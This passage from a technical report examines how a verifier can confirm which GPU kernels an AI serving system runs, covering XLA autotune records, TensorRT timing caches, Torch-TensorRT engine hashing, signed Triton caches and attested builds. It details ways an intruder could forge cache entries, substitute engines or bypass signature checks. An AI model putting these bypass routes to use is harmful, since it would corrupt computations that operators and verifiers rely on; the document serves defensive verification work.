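OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* shows an example of a stored autotuning result. The result describes the GPU by its compute capability, number of cores, clock speed, memory bandwidth and cache size. It also contains the HLO of one fusion, the kernel's measured time (31,744 nanoseconds) and the chosen configuration: tiles of 32 in each dimension, no split of the sum, one pipeline stage and four warps.

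A reviewer can read this file, which is hard to do with a cache of binaries. It is also less dangerous to load than a PyTorch cache, where a forged entry can let an attacker take over the whole process. A forged autotune record should only make XLA choose another configuration, unless the code that reads it has a bug. That choice could still slow the model down or change its rounding, so the record needs protection too.

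Like PyTorch's cache bundle, the record contains a time that varies from run to run, so a verifier should approve one particular file or hash only the choices.

### Rebuilding and comparing

These pieces suggest a recipe for checking XLA's output on a GPU:

1. The developer compiles the model on the intended type of GPU with autotuning on, then saves the unoptimized HLO and the autotune record.
2. The verifier reviews and approves a tuple of the HLO, the XLA version, the compiler flags, the GPU type and the autotune record.
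3. The server's image contains the record and sets the flags, including the one that forbids cache misses. The launch measurement covers all of this.
4. A measured program on the server hashes the code that XLA generates and reports the hash.
5. The verifier compiles the same HLO from the same tuple and compares its own hash with the server's.

The verifier may not need a GPU for the last step, because XLA's `hlo-opt` tool can compile for a GPU that is not present, using a text file with the GPU's specifications and a stored autotune record. The tool can write out the program at several stages, including the optimized HLO and the PTX. If the hashes differ, the verifier can compare these stages to find where the difference first appears. If the optimized HLO differs, XLA fused the operations differently or used other tile sizes. If the optimized HLO is the same but the PTX differs, the difference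 probably comes from the code generator.

This approach avoids the proliferation of hashes described earlier. The record fixes the tuner's choices, so each tuple should produce a single bundle of kernels. A model with four input sizes on two GPU types needs eight tuples per XLA version, however many near-ties the tuner found. The HLO also specifies where each kernel belongs in the model, so the verifier can compare the whole program and catch kernel substitution.

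The tuple has to include the flags because many of them change the generated program. OpenXLA lists flags that control, for example, whether XLA uses Triton for matrix multiplication and which operations it may fuse. XLA reads flags from an environment variable, so an operator could change them without editing the compiler or the model. The measured image therefore has to set the flags itself and ignore any others.

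XLA compiles each program for fixed tensor sizes, so a request with a new input size needs a new compilation, which will probably fail if cache misses are forbidden. The server therefore has to pad its inputs to a few approved sizes. AlphaFold 3 already does this, and four sizes covered all 60 molecular complexes in Pazienza's main study.

### The same choices, but perhaps not the same bytes

OpenXLA promises that when cache misses are forbidden, XLA will reuse the stored decisions or stop. It does not promise that the same decisions will produce the same PTX or machine code, which the recipe requires. Details such as generated names could change a file's bytes without affecting the arithmetic. Pazienza's GPU results are encouraging, but they compare predicted structures, and two different binaries can produce the same structure.

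A developer could test this directly with little effort by compiling one tuple many times, on several machines with and without a GPU, and comparing hashes at each stage. The test should include models that use cuBLAS and cuDNN, because OpenXLA's page on persisted autotuning discusses only kernels generated with Triton. If XLA still chooses among library kernels by live tuning, the record does not fix every choice.

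Even identical PTX can become different machine code. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that NVIDIA's assembler may reorder additions that it classifies as safe to move. If a program ships only PTX, the driver assembles that PTX when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results. The tuple should therefore also specify the versions of the driver, the assembler and NVIDIA's libraries.

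OpenXLA leaves cache invalidation and XLA version checks to the user, and recommends separate directories for different versions. If an operator upgrades XLA but keeps the old cache, XLA can reuse the old tile sizes for unchanged fusions without warning, although the new compiler may generate different code from them. If the new version produces a fusion that is not in the cache, XLA will tune it live or stop, depending on the flags. Some projects keep versions separate for their users. For example, *Persistent Compilation Cache*, from the Julia package Reactant.jl, which is built on XLA, describes a separate directory for each combination of XLA and package version. Reactant.jl users who choose their own directory have to keep the versions apart themselves.

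### JAX's compilation cache

JAX can also store whole compiled programs on disk. The cache is off until the developer chooses a location. According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, the key is made from:

- the unoptimized HLO
- the version of jaxlib, the package that contains JAX's compiled code
- the relevant XLA flags
- the number and arrangement of devices, and for GPUs the model name
- the compression algorithm
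- an optional string that the developer supplies

The key includes most of the recipe's tuple but omits the autotune record and the driver version. As with PyTorch, a matching key does not identify the stored program. A developer could put a hash of the record and the driver version in the optional string. This would give builds with different records different keys, but it would not stop an intruder from replacing a stored program.

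The compilation cache can also bypass the recipe. If JAX finds a stored program there, XLA does not compile it again and so never checks for a missing autotune entry. The server should start with either an empty cache or one that the verifier has already hashed. Hashing the cache directory will not cover every program, because by default JAX stores only those that took more than a second to compile.

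On a cluster, only one process writes to the cache and all processes can read from it, often through shared storage. A verifier then needs to check only one set of binaries for the whole cluster, but an intruder who can write to that storage can affect every machine. JAX can fill the cache in advance by simulating the cluster on a single machine, if that machine matches the cluster's GPU model and number of GPUs per process. An operator could do this before deployment and have the verifier approve the result.

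Some JAX programs do not suit either scheme. When a program calls back into Python while it runs, its HLO contains a memory address that changes from run to run, so JAX doesn't cache it. Custom rules for splitting an operation across devices cause a similar problem because JAX computes a new cache key every time. A verifier that hashes the raw HLO would also get a new hash on each run. For the custom rules, the JAX documentation suggests wrapping the operation in `shard_map`, which keeps the key stable.

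### TPUs

The recipe may be easier to apply to TPUs. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes how XLA compiles HLO for them into a lower-level form called LLO, and then into bundles of instructions that the chip executes together. Pazienza tested 1,500 structures on each of two TPU generations, and all were identical after recompilation with no special flags. Pazienza also compared the compiler's intermediate output for four input sizes and found that compiling the same HLO twice on each chip produced the same optimized program. This comparison is more direct evidence than the GPU tests provide, but it covers only the optimized HLO, not the final instructions.

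TPUs would need different tools, because the persisted autotuning and GPU specification files described above are for GPUs only. The tuple would include the version of libtpu, Google's TPU software library, instead of the GPU driver version, and each TPU generation would need its own reference values.

TPU programs can also depend on tuning done outside normal compilation. *TpuGraphs* (2023) describes a separate XLA autotuner that adjusts memory layouts, fusion, tile sizes and compiler flags, and that made some of Google's production models 10–20% faster. *CATWILD*, a poster about a tuning system for Google's TPUs, reports that the company uses more than 100,000 tuned configurations a day. The verifier would have to approve a tuned model's configuration along with the rest of the tuple, and repeat the approval whenever the tuner found a better configuration.

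## TensorRT engines and timing caches

TensorRT normally finishes tuning and compiling before deployment and writes the result to one file. A developer can put that file in the guest image, where the launch measurement covers it, so in this respect TensorRT suits an allowlist better than torch.compile or XLA. The verifier still needs evidence that the file implements the expected network. Rebuilding the network and comparing the files is an unreliable check, because two TensorRT builds of the same network often differ.

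### From a network to an engine

NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* calls the file an engine and the program that produces it the builder. The builder first fuses layers that match certain patterns, such as a convolution followed by ReLU.

For each layer of the fused network, the builder then chooses among implementations called tactics. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, the builder runs each tactic on the GPU for at least four iterations by default and averages the times. It keeps the fastest tactic that fits the developer's constraints, such as a limit on temporary memory. A build takes seconds for a small network and tens of minutes or longer for a large one. Developers can shorten the build by lowering the optimization level, which makes the builder search less and may produce a slower engine.

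The finished engine contains the model graph, the compiled tactics and almost all of the weights. Its hash covers those weights as well as the kernels, so each fine-tuned version of a model needs its own allowlist entry. An engine may also depend on plugins, custom layers whose code the developer supplies. NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* explains that developers can pack plugin libraries into the engine or ship them separately. The verifier also has to measure any libraries shipped separately.

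### Why two builds differ

When several tactics take about the same time, timing noise can affect which one TensorRT picks, as it can with XLA's autotuner. Two builds therefore typically do not give bit-identical results, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*. Running two builders on the same GPU at the same time disturbs the timings of both.

In *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic reported that two builds of one model with the same arguments produced engines of different sizes in TensorRT 5.1.2, a very old version. NVIDIA replied by pointing to a feature of version 7 that let developers select tactics themselves. It has since replaced that feature with the editable timing cache described below.

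Most of the variation arises during the build. In the same runtime environment, a finished engine gives the same output for the same input unless it contains layers that generate random numbers or scatter layers that write to the same position twice. The output for an input can also change with its position in the batch or with the other inputs in the batch. A verifier that has the same engine and reproduces the batches can therefore usually compare outputs exactly.

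### Making the builder choose the same tactics

NVIDIA suggests locking the GPU's clock frequency before a build. An idle GPU runs at a low frequency and takes time to speed up, so without the lock some tactics may run at a lower clock speed than others.

Developers can also raise the number of timing iterations, which makes the build longer. Suppose one tactic takes 100 microseconds and another 101, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 microseconds. After n iterations, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2√(2/n) microseconds. The builder would pick the slower tactic in about 24% of builds with four iterations, 16% with eight, and 0.2% with 64. Even with 64 iterations, a network with 40 such near-ties would get at least one slower tactic in about 9% of builds. Averaging also does little to correct for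 slow drift in the timings, such as drift caused by the GPU warming up during the build.

A timing cache stores the measured time of each tactic for a given layer configuration. The builder reuses those times for layers with the same configuration instead of measuring again. Two builds that share a network, a builder configuration and a timing cache can therefore select identical tactics.

The cache covers convolution, deconvolution, pooling, softmax, matrix multiplication, element-wise operations, shuffles and conversions between memory layouts. NVIDIA's list omits reductions and TopK, which finds the K largest values, so noise could still affect the builder's choices for those. If a covered layer has no entry in the cache, the builder by default times the layer and adds the result instead of stopping the build. New entries after a build therefore show that the builder based some choices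 on timings it took during that build.

The times stored in a timing cache apply only to one combination of device type, CUDA version, TensorRT version and relevant builder settings. Developers can tell TensorRT to ignore a mismatch, but NVIDIA advises against this because those times may lead to unsuitable tactics. A verifier should require the mismatch check to stay on.

The editable timing cache gives the developer direct control:

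1. The developer builds the engine with the flag `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE` and keeps the cache and the logs. For each layer, the logs list its name, its key, the available tactics and the selected one.
2. The developer uses the `update` function to assign one tactic to each layer that matters.
3. The developer builds again with the edited cache, and the builder uses the assigned tactics.

The edited cache plays the same role as XLA's autotune record, so the verifier could approve it along with the network, the versions, the builder settings and the GPU type, then follow a similar procedure. The verifier would normally need a GPU of the same type, because the builder times and compiles tactics on the local GPU. NVIDIA presents the editable cache as a way to get the same kernels in every build rather than an identical file, so a developer would have to test whether the bytes match, as with XLA.

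Since version 11.0, TensorRT has also required strong typing, so the model must specify the number format of every tensor. Earlier versions could choose formats for speed, so two builds might have run the same layer at different precisions. Strong typing removes that difference and puts the formats in the network, where a verifier can check them. It doesn't determine the tactics or the order of additions, and the builder still tries different data layouts. The builder may also pick a kernel that rounds the inputs of a 32-bit multiplication to about 16-bit precision, unless the developer turns off a setting called TF32. In version 10, developers could forbid such kernels but not force the builder to use them, so a verifier that needs predictable rounding should require TF32 to be off.

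### Executable code in the timing cache

By default, a timing cache includes a compilation cache, which holds code that the builder has compiled just in time. A reviewer could easily miss this and take the timing cache for a harmless list of measurements. Because of this code, NVIDIA tells developers to treat timing caches as executable build inputs by loading them only from a trusted store, verifying their integrity and origin, and restricting who can write to them. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance* shows that version 10, like version 11, saved the compiled code by default.

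An intruder who can alter the cache on a build machine may be able to get their own code into an engine, even if the verifier has approved the network, the builder and the settings. The developer would then unknowingly sign the altered engine, and the verifier would add the engine's hash to the allowlist.

The builder flag `kDISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE` keeps compiled code out of the timing cache. NVIDIA recommends it for any cache that crosses a trust boundary. Setting it on both the machine that writes the cache and the one that reads it is safest, since a file from elsewhere may already contain code. The measured times remain in the cache, so an intruder could still edit them to steer the builder toward another tactic, as with PyTorch's autotuning file, but only toward one that TensorRT itself offers.

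NVIDIA equates loading an untrusted TensorRT engine with running untrusted native code on the GPU and the host, and notes that the engine format has no sandbox. For multi-tenant servers, it recommends building engines on a trusted machine and sending them over a signed, integrity-checked channel.

Some engines contain CPU code by design. When a developer builds an engine to work with later TensorRT versions, the builder by default includes a small copy of the TensorRT runtime, and the application must give explicit permission before loading such an engine. Withholding that permission does not make an unknown engine safe, because NVIDIA's warning applies to all engines.

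### Engines for one GPU type or several

By default, an engine works only with the TensorRT version and type of GPU used to build it. TensorRT records the version and the GPU's compute capability (NVIDIA's number for an architecture and its features) in the engine, and will not load it if either differs. For smaller differences, such as the size of a cache or the number of processors on the chip, it only issues a warning. An engine built on an RTX 4080 will usually run on an RTX 4090, but somewhat more slowly than one built on the 4090.

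Developers can relax the hardware limits when they build the engine. The table follows NVIDIA's documentation for version 10.

| Compatibility level | Where the engine can run | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The type of GPU that built it | Usually fastest |
| `kSAME_COMPUTE_CAPABILITY` | Any GPU with the same compute capability | May be lower than the default, but generally better than `kAMPERE_PLUS` |
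| `kAMPERE_PLUS` | Ampere GPUs (2020) and all later architectures | May be lower, because the builder leaves out tactics that depend on one architecture |

A compatible engine shortens a verifier's allowlist. An operator with A100, H100 and B200 GPUs needs three engines per model by default, but only one with `kAMPERE_PLUS`. But if that engine relies on PTX for newer chips, its hash does not cover the machine code the driver generates. Most operators of large models would probably accept two more hashes per model to keep the faster kernels in the default engines.

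A related product, TensorRT-RTX, always leaves the final compilation until inference, so the engine's hash doesn't cover the kernels. It doesn't autotune, so timing noise is not a problem. It keeps the compiled kernels in a runtime cache for later runs. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Runtime Cache*, TensorRT-RTX checks whether the cache matches the GPU and software versions, and if the cache doesn't match, it recompiles the kernels without alerting the application. A server could therefore ship with an approved cache and still run newly compiled kernels after a software change.

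### What the engine inspector reveals

TensorRT includes an engine inspector that lists an engine's layers as text or JSON. By default it prints only layer names, but a developer can choose full detail or turn the inspector off when building the engine.

NVIDIA's documentation includes the full record for one fused layer. The layer's name joins the names of the three original nodes with plus signs, so a reviewer can see what the builder fused. The record describes a 1 × 1 convolution with ReLU, 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 8-bit numbers. It lists 131,072 weights, the expected 512 × 256. It also includes a 64-bit tactic number and the tactic's name, which is partly readable and indicates a kernel for the Ampere architecture with tiles of 256 × 128 × 64 and four pipeline stages.

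If two builds have different hashes, a developer can compare these records to find the layers where the tactics differ. A verifier could compare the layers with an expected architecture, but the records are incomplete. In version 10, the inspector could not show the layers inside some subgraphs that a newer optimizer handles. The records give the number of weights but not their values, and they identify a tactic by name and number without hashing its machine code. Someone could therefore forge an engine that keeps the approved names but contains different code.

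The inspector also works only on an engine that TensorRT has loaded, and loading an engine may run hostile code. A verifier that receives an engine from an operator it distrusts would therefore have to run the inspector on an isolated machine.

### The consistency check for safety engines

NVIDIA makes a separate safety runtime for cars, which runs only engines that the builder has made for it. It comes with a consistency checker that examines a finished engine. The checker's current interface, in *NvInferConsistency.h* for version 11.1, takes the engine's bytes and any plugin libraries, but not the source network or an expected hash.

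The checker's `validate` function returns true if the bytes encode a valid engine for the safety runtime, according to version 8.6.1 of NVIDIA's *nvinfer1::consistency::IConsistencyChecker Class Reference*. The checker examines individual layers, not just the file header. Until NVIDIA fixed the issue in version 8.6.12, it reported an error when an engine contained an unfused scaling layer with 8-bit inputs and outputs. But a valid safety engine for a different model should also pass, since the checker has no network to compare it with.

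The check is also meant to run during development rather than in the car. NVIDIA (2024) shipped the checker with the builder and other development tools, while the package for the certified system contained only the safety runtime, its headers and documentation. A verifier could likewise run the check once, before it approves an engine's hash.

Two other tools check the kernels. A kernel checker validates their CUDA C++ source and, since version 11, MLIR, a compiler representation, according to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*. NVIDIA (2026) has also announced a reference checker. It will run each compiled kernel from an engine on the target hardware with a set of boundary cases, compare the outputs with a separate CPU calculation, and report the layer if the difference exceeds a tolerance. This would be much stronger evidence than the consistency check,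 although a kernel could still fail on inputs outside the test set.

TensorRT 10 could check a network against a fixed list of permitted layers before building a safety engine. NVIDIA dropped this allowlist in version 11 and left the decision to the builder, because the fixed rules rejected acceptable networks. The rules could not account for fusion, input-size settings or all of the certified kernels. A verifier that relies on a list of permitted layers could also reject acceptable networks.

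These tools are part of NVIDIA's DriveOS software for vehicles. The safety runtime runs only on the Thor automotive chip, though developers can run safety engines on a data-center B200 with an uncertified proxy version of it.

### Torch-TensorRT's architecture hash

Torch-TensorRT, a library that lets PyTorch programs use TensorRT, comes closer to checking an architecture. It splits a model's operator graph into subgraphs for TensorRT and subgraphs that stay in PyTorch. If engine caching is on, it hashes each TensorRT subgraph without its weights and looks for a stored engine under that hash. If it finds one, it loads the engine and replaces the engine's weights with the model's current ones, a step called refitting. Otherwise it builds a new engine and saves it.

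PyTorch's two *Engine Caching* pages, one in the user guide and one in the design documentation, describe the hash differently.

| | User guide | Design page |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | SHA-256 over a canonicalized string of each node's operation type and target, with standard names for the inputs | Sets all parameters to zero, then hashes the graph with the code behind Inductor's own cache key |
| Input sizes and number formats | In the key, including the minimum, typical and maximum sizes | Not among the hash function's arguments |
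| Build settings | In the key if they affect the engine, such as the optimization level | Not among the hash function's arguments |
| Stored entry | The engine, tensor names, input specifications, a map of weight names and an output-memory setting | The engine, saved with input specifications and device information |

The differences matter if a verifier uses the hash as a reference value. Changing the optimization level would change the key under the user guide's scheme but not under the design page's. The user guide covers features of TensorRT 10.14, so it probably reflects newer code, but a verifier should read the source of the exact release.

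Both descriptions also leave doubt about what the hash covers. PyTorch's graph format stores a node's target, which is the function it calls, separately from its arguments. If the user guide's string contains only operation types and targets, x − y and y − x would have the same hash. That would also give ordinary users wrong results, so the real code probably includes the arguments. The code on the design page sets only parameters to zero. PyTorch stores some other learned values, such as the running averages in batch normalization, as buffers, and these might still affect a hash that is supposed to depend only on the architecture.

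### Finding an engine without checking it

Torch-TensorRT's hash resembles the architecture check that a verifier would want. It depends on the operator graph and stays the same when a developer fine-tunes the model or makes harmless name changes. But Torch-TensorRT has no list of approved hashes, and it builds an engine when given an unknown architecture.

As with PyTorch's own caches, an engine stored under a matching key may not implement the graph. If an intruder saves an engine for xW + b under the key for relu(xW + b), the program loads it. Refitting should also succeed, because TensorRT checks the names and sizes of the weights, which are the same in both networks. The model then runs without its ReLU, although its graph and weights match what the verifier approved.

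The documented key also omits the GPU model and the TensorRT version. TensorRT's checks at loading should catch most mismatches, but they are designed to prevent crashes and bad performance, not to detect forgeries. Someone who forges an engine can build it for the right GPU and version.

A verifier could turn the lookup into a check by keeping a list that pairs each approved graph hash with the hash of an approved engine. Before loading the engine, a measured program on the server would check both hashes against the list and refuse to continue if either was missing. The operations that stay in PyTorch would need a separate check.

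Such a list would be easier to maintain with weightless engines, which Torch-TensorRT supports with TensorRT 10.14 and later. The stored engine contains no refittable weights, so many fine-tuned versions of a model can share one engine hash, and the verifier can measure each set of weights separately. These engines lose some speed. If every weight must remain replaceable, TensorRT may be unable to fuse a convolution with GELU, a common activation function, because it can't build GELU's constants into the kernel. Developers can avoid part of this slowdown by marking only certain weights as replaceable. For each pair in the list, the verifier would still have to trust the party that built the engine and recorded its hash.

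## Signing a finished kernel cache or attesting the compiler

A verifier that cannot predict a kernel's hash can still accept the kernel by checking where it came from. A trusted party can test the finished kernel and sign it, or attested hardware can show that an approved compiler generated it from approved inputs.

### Signing the entries in Triton's cache

Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) introduces Triton Cache Extensions, which check a signature when Triton looks up a stored kernel. Without them, Triton loads any entry with a matching key. Red Hat is unsure whether an intruder could fully exploit this, but sees ample opportunity for corruption and denial of service. The extensions are still under development and not a supported product.

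They rely on an option to replace Triton's cache manager, the component that finds a kernel's stored files. The replacement searches a list of caches in order, and each cache can have its own public key. A developer would use it as follows:

1. Run the program at small scale with an empty cache, so that Triton compiles the kernels.
2. Test the kernels and choose the ones to use in production.
3. Copy those kernels' files to a new directory, update the file paths stored with them, and sign every file with a private key.
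4. On the production machines, set environment variables that select the new cache manager and point it to the signed directory and the public key.

If all the signatures match, the cache manager passes the file names to Triton's loader. If any signature does not match, it raises an error, which usually stops the program.

Red Hat demonstrated this on an AMD system with a kernel that adds two vectors. They signed a copy of the kernel's files, deleted the originals, and ran the program again. Triton used the signed copy without recompiling the kernel. Red Hat then overwrote one of the signed files, `add_kernel.amdgcn`, with 4,096 random bytes, and the next run failed with the error "Invalid signature". That file holds the kernel's assembly code, and the GPU runs a separate binary file. Red Hat had signed both, so a damaged binary should cause the same error.

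The extensions cannot sign kernels during JIT compilation, because Triton writes the full path of each file into a group file at compile time. Moving the kernel to the signed directory means rewriting those paths, which would invalidate any earlier signature. Signing after the move also improves security, because the production machines never need the private key. If they could sign their own kernels, an intruder on one of them could probably do so too.

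### How a kernel can avoid the check

Red Hat's demonstration let Triton fall back to JIT compilation when a kernel was missing from the signed cache, and store the result, unsigned, in the ordinary cache. This fallback keeps a server running when it needs an unexpected kernel, but weakens the protection. An intruder with write access to both directories could delete a signed entry and put an altered kernel in the ordinary cache under the same key. Triton would then find no signed entry and probably load the altered kernel. A verifier should therefore require the fallback to be off, so that a missing kernel stops the program.

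PyTorch and vLLM can bypass the check even during normal operation. Both take compiled kernels from Triton, keep them in their own caches and load them with their own code. According to Red Hat, a replacement cache manager can act only once, when the program first invokes Triton. On a warm start, PyTorch unpacks the binaries from its own cache without calling the cache manager. The extensions therefore offer little protection to a typical language-model server, which gets many of its Triton kernels through torch.compile.

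Red Hat also signed only one of the three cache directories that the vector-addition program created, the one that held the kernel. The other two contained driver stubs and other generated binaries, which Triton loads by a different route. The stubs load the kernel onto the GPU, so an intruder who replaced one could presumably make it load something else.

An intruder who can write to the directory could also swap a file in the short gap between checking and use, because the cache manager returns only file names and the stub then opens the files itself. Making the directory read-only would prevent this.

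If each signature covers only a file's contents, an intruder could swap two signed kernels or restore an old one with a known bug. The developer could instead sign a single list that pairs each cache key with the hashes of its files and includes a version number.

This assumes the signer is honest. A dishonest operator with the private key can sign anything, so the verifier, or someone it trusts, would have to hold the key. The launch measurement would also have to cover the public key, the cache manager and the environment variables that select it. Otherwise the operator could choose another cache manager. A developer could also do this by accident, because other software uses the same variable. For example, NVIDIA's *core.ssm.triton_cache_manager* describes a replacement that prevents cache errors when a model runs across several GPUs. Selecting it directly would turn off the signature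 check.

### Signing the whole cache

Signing PyTorch's or vLLM's cache as a whole avoids the bypass. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) presents Model Cache Vault, a tool that packs a complete Triton or vLLM cache into a container image. The developer signs the image with Cosign, a widely used tool. Before a server starts, a separate container can verify the signature and unpack the cache.

In Red Hat's test with Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with two AMD GPUs, the packed cache cut startup time from 112 seconds to 62, so operators have a reason to use the tool even if no verifier asks them to. Cosign's usual workflow permanently records each signature in a public log. A verifier could search that log for caches that the developer signed but did not disclose.

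Model Cache Vault checks the cache when unpacking it, not each time a program loads a kernel, so it misses later changes if the unpacked directory stays writable. The tool also compares the GPU type in the image's label with the GPU in the machine. Red Hat describes an example in which this comparison fails, but the accompanying log shows a compatible cache, so users should test the comparison before relying on it. If no suitable image exists, the server compiles its kernels as usual. Red Hat considers this fallback an advantage over compiling everything in advance, but a verifier would have to forbid it.

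### A read-only cache in the measured image

The developer can also put the finished cache in the guest image and mount it read-only. The launch measurement then covers every file, including the driver stubs, and the developer has no signing key to protect. But any change to the cache requires a new image and a new reference value. With signatures, the developer can add kernels without changing the image, which contains only the public key.

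The table shows how each approach handles common changes for a program that uses Triton directly.

| Event | Does Triton find a stored kernel? | Signed cache | Read-only cache in the measured image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache miss | No | Triton compiles an unsigned kernel, or stops if the fallback is off | Triton compiles a kernel if it has another place to write, and otherwise probably stops |
| New input shape | Only if an existing kernel also handles that shape | The developer tests and signs any new kernel | The verifier approves a new image if the shape needs a new kernel |
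| New GPU type | No, because the key includes the architecture | The developer signs another set of kernels | The verifier approves an image with another set |
| Driver update | Usually yes, because the key does not include the driver version | The signatures stay valid, but the verifier must approve the image with the new driver | The verifier approves a new image |

Cache misses on a production server should be rare if the developer runs every expected input shape before finishing the cache. After a driver update, the kernels need new tests even though their old signatures remain valid, because those signatures show only that the kernels passed under the old driver.

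The two approaches also work together. The image can hold the kernels a server needs at startup, and a signed cache can supply later additions. Red Hat likewise suggests signatures as a supplement to read-only images.

### Trusting the output of a measured compiler

Signing works for kernels that somebody has already tested, but not for those that a server generates for itself. For these, the verifier could rely on the compiler, with an allowlist of compiler images instead of kernels. If the verifier can establish which compiler ran and everything it read, and if nothing else could alter the output, then the kernel must be one that this compiler generates from those inputs. Timing noise no longer matters, because every candidate that the autotuner might pick comes from the approved compiler.

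Builders of ordinary software already use this argument. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that compiles programs inside a confidential virtual machine. The system hashes the source code, dependencies and tools, runs the build, and hashes the results. It records these hashes in one document, then puts the document's hash in the data that the CPU signs. To check a program without repeating the build, the verifier confirms that the signature is genuine, that the virtual machine's measurement is on its allowlist, that the signed data matches the document, and that the document contains the program's hash.

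The compiled program can even remain secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) defines a similar record as

d = (H(source), H(build configuration), measurement of the artifact)

The hardware signs H(d), and the verifier receives d but not the source or the artifact. An AI company could use such a record to show where its kernels came from without disclosing them.

Rebuilding requires less trust in hardware than attestation does, but more work. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) says that it takes the complete set of tools, a deterministic build, and about as much computing power as the original build used. The XLA recipe described earlier is deterministic only if the same tuning choices always produce the same bytes. An attested build doesn't have to be deterministic, but anyone who can forge the CPU's report can also forge the origin of every kernel.

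An attested build, like a launch measurement, establishes only identity. Arko and Asad point out that if the source contains a backdoor, the build reproduces it.

torch.compile poses a further problem because it runs inside the model's own Python process. A hostile model program could change the compiler in memory, or replace a kernel before anything hashes it. The verifier therefore has to approve the program as well, or have the compilation done elsewhere. Arko and Asad describe an earlier system by Hugenroth and colleagues that runs the build in a sandbox, so that the project's code cannot interfere with the program recording the hashes. Kettle does not have such a sandbox yet. For torch.compile, a sandboxed builder could compile the model once and send the finished cache to the servers.

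### What the measurement has to cover

The argument fails if the compiler reads anything that the verifier does not know about.

| Input | What could happen if the verifier does not check it |
|---|---|
| Source, including hand-written kernels | An approved compiler compiles the wrong computation |
| Compiler, including its plugins and assembler | A changed compiler pass alters every kernel |
| Flags | The compiler fuses operations differently or uses another precision |
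| Environment variables | Triton loads a replacement kernel or a compiler plugin |
| GPU driver | The driver turns the same PTX into different machine code |
| Autotune records | The compiler chooses a slower kernel or one that rounds differently |
| Imported caches | The GPU runs code that the approved compiler never generated |

Developers can easily overlook environment variables because they appear in neither the source code nor the compiler's files. According to PyTorch, setting `TRITON_PLUGIN_PATHS` makes Triton load a compiler plugin, which can change how Triton compiles all later kernels. Plugins also handle their own cache hashing. If a plugin does this badly, Triton may load the plugin but reuse a kernel compiled without it, or reuse a kernel compiled with the plugin when it is no longer loaded. As with XLA's flags, the measured image should set the relevant variables and clear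 the rest.

A forged autotune record should only affect which of its own kernels the compiler chooses, so developers could tune kernels on an ordinary machine and import the record into the measured one. This would also avoid using GPU timers in confidential mode, where they are unreliable. TensorRT's timing caches can contain executable code, so they count as imported caches rather than autotune records.

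### Caches that other machines can write to

Imported caches are common because compilation is slow. The documentation for SGLang, another program that serves language models, includes instructions for generating the cache on one machine and shipping it to the others (*Enabling cache for torch.compile*). Replicate's containers load a shared cache when they start and update it when they shut down normally.

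If ten servers share such a cache and an intruder controls one of them, the intruder can save an altered kernel under a valid key. The other nine servers will load it the next time they start, and their launch measurements will not change, as in the warm start described earlier. Measuring the compiler therefore proves nothing about a kernel unless the verifier can also confirm that the kernel did not come from an unchecked cache.

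The simplest remedy is to start with no cache. Setting `TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES=1` turns off all of PyTorch's compile-time caching, so the server must compile everything each time it starts. Alternatively, the server can start with an empty cache and keep it where the host cannot change it. If the default directory (PyTorch's example is `/tmp/torchinductor_myusername`) is on an ordinary disk, a hostile host can edit the files between restarts even though it can't read the guest's memory. The guest could instead keep the cache in its encrypted memory, but would lose it at each restart.

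The servers could keep the speed of a shared cache and require evidence for each entry. A measured builder would compile the kernels and attach an attestation report that covers the entry's hash and cache key, and each server would check the report before loading the entry. The builder must not have used an unchecked cache itself, because it could then attach a valid report to a kernel that another machine had altered.

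### Logging new kernels as they appear

A server can also report each kernel that it generates by using TDX's run-time registers. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, software in the guest has been able to extend them since version 6.16 by writing a 48-byte value to a file, which is exactly the size of a SHA-384 hash. If hᵢ is the hash of the i-th new kernel, the register changes as follows:

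Rᵢ = SHA-384(Rᵢ₋₁, hᵢ)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it back to an earlier value while the guest is running. A measured program would hash each new kernel, write the hash to a log, extend the register with it, and only then let the GPU load the kernel. The verifier would recompute the register value from the log and compare it with the one the CPU signed. If someone has removed or changed a log entry, the values will differ.

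The verifier needs the log because it cannot keep a list of acceptable register values. The final value depends on the order in which the compiler finishes its kernels, and that order may vary when it compiles several at once. Forty kernels can finish in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders.

Some of the necessary software exists. *Runtime Attestation*, a documentation page from the Confidential Containers project, describes an interface through which a workload can log arbitrary data. The project's agent keeps the log and sends it to the verifier, which compares it with the hardware evidence. Not all hardware has the registers this requires. A machine without them could put a hash of the whole log in the data that the CPU signs, but the log would then be unprotected between reports.

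Linux's file-measurement system, IMA, is not a substitute. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) use IMA to detect executable files that are not on a declared list, but they warn that it may miss code generated at run time. Compilers would have to log their kernels explicitly.

*IMA Event Log* explains that Linux adds an entry to the log before extending the register, so a report requested between the two steps comes with an extra log entry but never lacks one. If a log of generated kernels works the same way, its verifier should allow for extra entries at the end and request another report to confirm them.

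Logging detects an unapproved kernel but does not stop it. Spina and colleagues recommend collecting evidence every 60 seconds by default, so with that setting a kernel could run for up to a minute before the verifier detected it. To prevent this, the server would have to wait for approval before loading each new kernel. The log can also be incomplete, because if PyTorch loads a kernel by a route that the measured program doesn't monitor, the log will omit that kernel and still look consistent.

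### PAL*M and operations on language models

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to whole operations on generative models, such as training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat. The prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. A company could use it to show a regulator that a model came from a particular dataset without revealing the model or the dataset.

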